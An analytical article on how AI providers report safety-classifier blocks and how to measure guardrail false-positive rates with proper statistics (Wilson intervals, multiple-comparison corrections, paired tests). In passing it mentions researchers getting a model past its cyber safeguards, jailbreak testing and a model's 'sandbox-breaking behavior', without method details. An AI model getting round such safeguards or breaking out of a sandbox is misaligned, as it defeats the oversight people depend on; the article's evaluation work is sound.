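Anthropic made the cyber classifier stricter before later loosening it. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give the size of the increase.

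In its September announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic claimed that its cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before" and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two figures match only if nearly all interventions were false positives or if correct blocks also fell by about 60%.

Part of the fall comes from a change of policy, as Anthropic points out. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, though it is still not allowed to develop exploits for them. In June, Anthropic listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers blocked on purpose, so blocking such a request was correct then but would be a false positive under the September policy. Allowing these requests reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless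 requests from harmful ones.

Invented numbers make it easier to separate the two effects. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones intervene 40 times on the same requests:

| Old interventions that the new policy allows | Other interventions, before and after | Fall in other interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 → 40 | 60% |
| 30 | 70 → 40 | 43% |
| 60 | 40 → 40 | 0% |

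All three rows fit the headline figure of 60%, and Anthropic doesn't say which is closest to the truth. It could find out by running one set of requests through both classifiers and labelling each request under both policies. The fall is also measured against the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If that means the stricter July classifier, some of the fall only reverses an earlier increase that Anthropic never quantified.

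### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

These figures also imply a share for each category. If cyber and biology caused all of Fable 5.1's blocks, and cyber's share was *c*, then 60*c* + 40(1 − *c*) = 55, so *c* is 75%. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, since a true total of 53% would give 65% and a total of 57% would give 85%. If other classifiers also caused some blocks and those didn't change, cyber's share was higher. Either way, cyber was probably the larger source of blocks on these three products by the autumn, whereas biology had dominated on Claude.ai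 before August. A team that still put most of its effort into biology would probably have been working on the smaller source of blocks.

Each of these announcements describes the change in blocks more precisely than the change in misses, apart from the one in July:

| Date | Change | Effect on blocks | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | New cyber classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure | Over 99% of attempts with one known technique blocked |
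| August | Revised biology classifier | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session down about 60% | Testers found no critical-severity jailbreak |
| November | Fable 5.2 | All blocks down about 55% | Anthropic calls the safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's |

None of the last three entries is a false negative rate. A search for severe jailbreaks tests the worst a skilled attacker can do and doesn't measure how often the classifier misses ordinary prohibited requests. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives no error rates for the safeguards and refers readers to the model's system card for safety results.

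The June launch came with better evidence, but only for cybersecurity. One of Anthropic's external partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, both with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The system complied with none of them. Repeating this test on every new version, and adding an equivalent for biology, would help show whether the classifiers missed more harmful requests when they blocked less.

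### Refusal categories in the API

Customers don't have to rely on Anthropic's averages. The category field in each API refusal lets them sort the blocks in their own traffic. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can take five values, besides being empty:

| Category | Type of request | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Could help with malware or exploits | No |
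| `bio` | Could help with dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Could help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Asks the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Falls under another part of the usage policy | No |

Suppose a company that makes hospital software sends 2,000 harmless requests and gets 60 refusals, or 3%. When the developers sort the refusals by category, 42 fall under `reasoning_extraction`, 15 under `bio` and 3 under `cyber`. The 42 all come from one line in the company's instructions, which tells the model to write down its thinking before it answers, and not from the medical content, as the developers had assumed. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and advises customers to change the prompt. Deleting that line would fix 70% of the failures. For the biology refusals, the company could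 set up a fallback or apply to Anthropic's programme for life scientists.

The count is easy to get wrong when fallback is on, because the final response looks like an ordinary answer and the category appears only in a marker at the point where the model changed. Later messages that go straight to the fallback model have no marker, so the developers also have to check the list of models that ran. They could instead start a new conversation for every test request.

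Sorting by the user's question can also mislead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. If a nurse asks for a summary of a meeting and attaches minutes that discuss a virus, the refusal may fall under `bio` even though the question has nothing to do with biology. If the log stores only the question, a reviewer would not be able to see why the request was blocked.

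The refusal category now also affects whether a customer is charged. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the customer receives no output, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, the developer documentation says it charges in the categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives", while the help page says it charges where false positive rates are lowest. A category with little traffic can have few false positives but a high rate, so the two descriptions may refer to different categories. Neither page gives the volumes or rates.

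Biology is among the categories where Anthropic charges for refusals, only months after it blocked almost the whole subject. The August revision presumably made that possible. A vaccine researcher whose request falls under the dual-use rule still pays, because the block is correct by Anthropic's standard. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a refused request with 100,000 tokens of uncached documents costs $1, plus any charge for a fallback model. Cyber refusals before any output remain free, which suggests that Anthropic still considers its cyber classifier too error-prone to charge for.

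OpenAI has a similar arrangement in Codex, its coding agent. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI wrote in its documentation that classifiers would reroute suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that it expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Because the rerouting applies only to cybersecurity, a developer at least knows which kind of classifier was responsible. But "a very small portion of traffic" gives no number and is blended across all traffic, so a security engineer who analyses malware all day could still be rerouted every few minutes.

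## When bucketed results mislead

A security engineer who wants the error rate for her own kind of work needs bucketed results, but buckets are often small, like the 15 questions per subject in the Fable 5 probe. An unusually high or low rate in a small bucket may be due to chance, especially if the tester compared many buckets. Even a real difference between buckets may come from the prompts rather than the detector.

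### Intervals for small buckets

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method takes the observed rate *p* from *n* cases and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Fable 5 blocked 15 of 15 biology questions, so *p* is 1, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. That can't be right, because a classifier that blocks 95% of such questions would block 15 in a row almost half the time.

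The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It includes every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but it calculates the standard error from the candidate rate. For biology, a true rate of 85% stays in the interval because 15 out of 15 is 1.6 standard errors above it. A true rate of 70% drops out because 15 out of 15 is 2.5 standard errors above it. Solving for the two limits, with *z* = 1.96, gives

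(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

These are the intervals for the probe:

| Subject | Blocked | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48% to 89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36% to 80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30% to 75% |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 of 15 each | 0% to 20% each |

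In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies it for large samples. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval came close to 95% even with very few questions. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact alternative, contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary.

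The Wilson interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes the cases were sampled at random, but the probe used the first questions in each file. The interval also can't correct for a bucket that mixes several types of failure.

### Buckets with no failures

For a bucket with no failures, the rule of three gives a quick 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. If that rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives almost exactly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and states it for more than 30 patients.

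Fable 5 blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but it might still block up to 3/45, or 6.7%, of such questions. LLaDA-Guard had a perfect score on the 339 trigger-word prompts, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.9%. To show a rate below 0.05%, a company would need to test 6,000 harmless prompts without a block.

These limits are deliberately pessimistic, so combining them can overstate the overall risk. Suppose a guardrail makes no errors in 20 buckets of 30 cases each. The limit for each bucket is 10%, so averaging them gives 10% for the whole guardrail. But pooling all 600 cases gives a limit of 0.5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this compounding of pessimism and warns that it can make comparisons between risks incoherent.

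Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also warn that cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend starting from what is already known, such as the detector's error rate in earlier tests, and updating that with the new result. This gives more realistic estimates for small buckets, but someone has to choose the starting point, and a company could choose a flattering one.

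### Biology and virology in the Fable 5 probe

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* presents the higher block rate for biology than for virology as a key finding. The intervals for the two subjects overlap, but this alone doesn't show whether the difference is significant, because two rates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little.

Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. Fable 5 answered 4 of the 30 questions in these two subjects, and all 4 were about virology. If the subject made no difference, the chance of this would be

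(15/30) × (14/29) × (13/28) × (12/27) ≈ 0.05

The chance that all 4 were about biology is the same, and a two-sided test counts both possibilities. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this uneven if there is no real difference, is therefore about 0.10. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less, so the probe doesn't establish that Fable 5 blocked biology more often.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is overly cautious with small samples. They prefer a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For these counts, it gives a probability of about 98% that biology's true block rate was higher.

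That sounds much stronger, but it doesn't account for biology being the most extreme of several subjects. The tester had planned to compare a group of three ordinary subjects (biology, chemistry and medicine) with the subjects where blocks were expected. Fable 5 blocked 32 of the 45 questions in the ordinary group (71%) and 73% of the virology questions, so there is almost no difference on the planned comparison.

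### How many cases a bucket needs

To plan a test, a team has to decide what difference it wants to detect. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 1% from one of 3%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of cases needed in each bucket is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.03, this comes to about 770 cases per bucket, or more than 15,000 for twenty buckets. Larger differences take far fewer cases to detect. Telling 10% from 30% takes only about 60 per bucket. A small test can therefore find a category with a high failure rate, but it can't show that two categories with low failure rates are equally good.

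The formula assumes that cases are independent, but in many test sets they aren't. Suppose a team writes 20 harmless questions, translates each into ten languages, and finds that the guardrail blocks 20 of the 200 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the interval would be 7% to 15%. But if the 20 blocks come from two questions blocked in all ten languages, the team has effectively seen 2 failures in 20, and the interval is 3% to 30%.

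Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity among results within each group of related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Another remedy is to treat each original question and its paraphrases as one unit, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. That paper also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

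Treating related results as independent can change a study's conclusion. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 people. When they treated the recordings as independent, the data suggested that particular combinations of race and gender had effects beyond those of race and gender separately (p < 0.001), but the evidence for this disappeared once they averaged each speaker's results.

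Running each prompt several times helps if the guardrail's verdicts vary from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference by almost half. But repeating prompts doesn't measure how the guardrail would treat prompts that aren't in the test.

### Testing many buckets at once

Suppose a guardrail has the same error rate in all 20 of its buckets, and a tester checks each bucket for a difference at the 5% level. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that highlights the bucket with the lowest p-value will therefore usually be highlighting a difference that is due to chance.

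Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the results before it count as significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It accepts some false alarms but keeps their expected share of the significant results at or below 5%:

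1. Sort the *m* p-values in the same way.
2. Compare the *k*th smallest with *k* × 0.05/*m*.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. That result and all those before it count as significant.

The eight subjects in the Fable 5 probe make 28 pairs. Here are the results of Fisher's test on all of them:

| Comparison | Pairs | p-value | Significant by Holm | Significant by Benjamini–Hochberg |
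|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology with each of the four subjects that had no blocks | 4 | 0.00000001 | Yes | Yes |
| Virology with each of those four | 4 | 0.00005 | Yes | Yes |
| Chemistry with each of those four | 4 | 0.0007 | Yes | Yes |
| Medicine with each of those four | 4 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |
| Biology with medicine | 1 | 0.006 | No | Yes |
| Biology with chemistry | 1 | 0.017 | No | Yes |
| Biology with virology | 1 | 0.10 | No | No |
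| All other pairs | 9 | above 0.4 | No | No |

Biology with medicine has the 17th smallest p-value. Holm's limit at that point is 0.05/12, or 0.004, and the Benjamini–Hochberg limit is 17 × 0.05/28, or 0.03. The probe's main result survives both corrections, since Fable 5 clearly blocked the biology, chemistry and medicine subjects more often than the other four. (Holm's guarantee holds even when the tests are related, as these are. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee needs independence or certain kinds of positive relationship between the tests.)

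The number *m* has to include every comparison the tester made, not only the ones in the report. The software in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does this automatically. Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, which gives 36 pairs to compare. After Holm's correction, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 percentage points on a test of 14,042 questions. The true number of nonsignificant gaps may be smaller, because the models' answers to individual questions weren't public and Chandrahas had to treat the nine results as independent.

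Any correction for multiple comparisons also makes real faults harder to find. A safety team may lose more by overlooking a fault in its biology classifier than by spending an afternoon on a false alarm, so it can use a lenient rule to choose which buckets to investigate and then test each one on fresh prompts. If the team picks one word out of 500 before collecting the new prompts, it can test that word at the 5% level without correcting for the other 499. Outsiders still can't correct for comparisons that a company made but didn't mention.

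### Borrowing information from other buckets

Some buckets will always be small. Herlihy and colleagues describe a set of 5,000 hospital patients in which only 6 were Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the 32 groups by race, age and gender had fewer than 25 people. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the very problem they should be looking for.

Structured regression uses related groups to improve the estimate for a small one. A guardrail team with few Welsh chemistry prompts could learn something from its other Welsh prompts and its other chemistry prompts. The model estimates each bucket's error rate as

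overall level + effect of the topic + effect of the language + adjustment for this bucket

It chooses these numbers to minimise

Σ (estimate − observed rate)² / *σ*² + *λ* × (sum of the sizes of all effects and adjustments)

The first part keeps the estimates close to the observed rates. It divides by *σ*², the variance of each observed rate, so large buckets count for more. The second part penalises every departure from the overall level. If *λ* is 0, the estimates equal the observed rates, and if *λ* is very large, every bucket gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose *λ* by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

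They tested the method on samples of 5,000 from a set of 73,988 hospital admissions, where they could calculate each group's true rate from the full set. The estimates were considerably more accurate than the observed rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. Two older, simpler methods were similarly accurate, but they have no standard way to calculate confidence intervals.

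One of these simpler methods, empirical Bayes, shows what happens to an outlier:

estimate = *μ* + (*Z* − *μ*) × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *Z* is the bucket's observed rate, *μ* is the average over buckets and *τ* is the typical spread of the true rates. Suppose the average error rate is 5%, the spread is 5 percentage points, and the guardrail fails on a third of Welsh chemistry prompts:

| Failures | Observed rate | Estimate |
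|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | 33% | 17.5% |
| 50 of 150 | 33% | 30% |

With 15 cases, the method attributes more than half of the excess to chance. That is a sensible assumption for most buckets, but if Welsh chemistry really fails a third of the time, the estimate makes the fault look half as bad as it is. In the speech data, structured regression similarly pulled the highest error rate (for Black men) and the lowest (for white women) towards the average.

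A team should therefore print the observed count beside the estimate, and treat a high observed rate in a small bucket as a reason to collect more cases. The method needs more testing before guardrail teams rely on it, since Herlihy and colleagues tried it only on hospital and speech data.

### When the prompts differ between buckets

Even a precisely measured difference between two buckets may not mean that the detector handles one of them badly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make this argument about models that predict outcomes for groups of people:

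1. Some cases are uncertain, so even the best possible model will get a share of them wrong.
2. Groups often differ in how many uncertain cases they contain.
3. The best possible model will therefore usually have different error rates for different groups.

A guardrail has uncertain cases too. Suppose the policy lets a nurse ask how much insulin would kill a patient, but not someone who plans to poison a relative. A detector that receives only the question will be wrong about one of them. Such questions are more common in medicine than in cooking, so a higher error rate in medicine would not prove that a better detector is possible.

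In other cases, a second feature of the prompts explains the difference. In this invented test, a detector wrongly flags harmless legal prompts more than three times as often as cookery prompts:

| | Legal | Cookery |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 2 of 100 (2%) | 9 of 450 (2%) |
| Long prompts | 48 of 400 (12%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| All prompts | 50 of 500 (10%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |

Legal prompts look worse only because most of them include a long contract. Among prompts of similar length, the topic makes no difference. This mixing effect is related to Simpson's paradox. If a team relaxed the detector for legal topics, everyone else who pastes in a long document would still have the same problem.

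Pfohl and colleagues propose checking for this by reweighting the combined results for all groups so that the suspected feature has the same distribution as in the group of interest. In the example, 20% of legal prompts are short and 80% are long. With those weights, the false positive rate for the whole test is 20% × 2% + 80% × 12%, or 10%. That equals the legal rate, so length explains the entire gap. If the reweighted rate had been 6%, 4 points of the gap would remain unexplained.

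Pfohl and colleagues tried the check on US census data. One model predicted income better for some racial and ethnic groups than for others, largely because the groups differed in other characteristics. Those characteristics explained much less of the gap between groups for a model that predicted who had public health insurance.

The check doesn't show whether the detector could be better. It may flag long prompts because they contain more ambiguous text, or because its developers trained it only on short ones. The reweighted gap is zero either way. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always separate poor models from differences in the data. Whatever the cause, legal users still lose one harmless request in ten.

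Testers also need to choose carefully which features they control for. If a tester controlled for words such as "plaintiff" and "clause", almost no cookery prompts would be left to compare with the legal ones. The topic would seem to have no effect because the tester had controlled for the topic itself.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

When a team compares two versions of a guardrail, it can remove many of these differences by giving both versions the same prompts. Suppose the old version wrongly blocks 30 of 200 harmless chemistry prompts and the new one blocks 20. If the versions had received different prompts, the p-value would be about 0.13, and the improvement could easily be chance. With the same prompts, only those where the verdict changed matter:

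| Blocked only by the old version | Blocked only by the new version | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.15 |

Both rows are consistent with a fall from 30 blocks to 20. In the first, the new version does better on almost every prompt where the two versions disagree. In the second, it fixed 25 prompts but broke 15 others, which the team should look into even though the total improved. The p-values come from McNemar's test and give the probability that flipping a fair coin for each disagreement would produce a split at least this uneven.

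Pairing works because some prompts are hard for both versions, and comparing the versions prompt by prompt cancels out that shared difficulty. If *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example for planning a paired test seems to contain a slip here. It gives a reduction of one third and a sample size of about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, but Miller's formula gives one half and about 730.

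Pairing can't remove random variation in the verdicts. As a safeguard, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two runs of the same model. If an unchanged guardrail gives different verdicts on 14 of 200 prompts between runs, 14 changed verdicts after an update are not surprising.

The probe's write-up lists the question file and scripts needed to repeat it. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August, so a tester could run the same 120 questions through the updated version and compare the old and new verdicts on each question.

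### Why the worst bucket improves by itself

Teams usually repair the bucket with the worst score, but that bucket tends to improve on a retest even if nobody repairs it. This is regression to the mean. A bucket can score worst because its true failure rate is high or because of bad luck, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

Suppose a guardrail has a true error rate of 10% in each of 20 buckets, and a team tests it on 50 cases per bucket. On average, the bucket with the most failures will have about 9, or 18.5%. If the team changes nothing and tests that bucket on 50 new cases, it should expect 5 failures, or 10%. If the team had adjusted the detector between the two tests, it would probably have credited the adjustment with cutting errors by nearly half.

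The empirical Bayes formula also predicts the size of this effect. The Welsh chemistry bucket failed 5 times in 15, or 33%. If the formula's assumptions are right, the bucket's expected error rate on new prompts is 17.5%, even before any repair.

If verdicts vary from run to run, some prompts collected as failures will pass on a rerun even though nothing was fixed.

To measure a repair fairly, the team should choose the bucket first, then collect new prompts for it and run both the old and the new version on them. Bad luck in the first test can't affect this comparison, because it uses none of the original prompts. An unrepaired bucket that scored similarly badly in the first test is a useful control. If it improved by the same amount, the repair probably did little.

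Outsiders often can't make the full comparison. Fable 5's classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, so a tester who didn't send the new prompts before August presumably can't find out how the launch version would have handled them.
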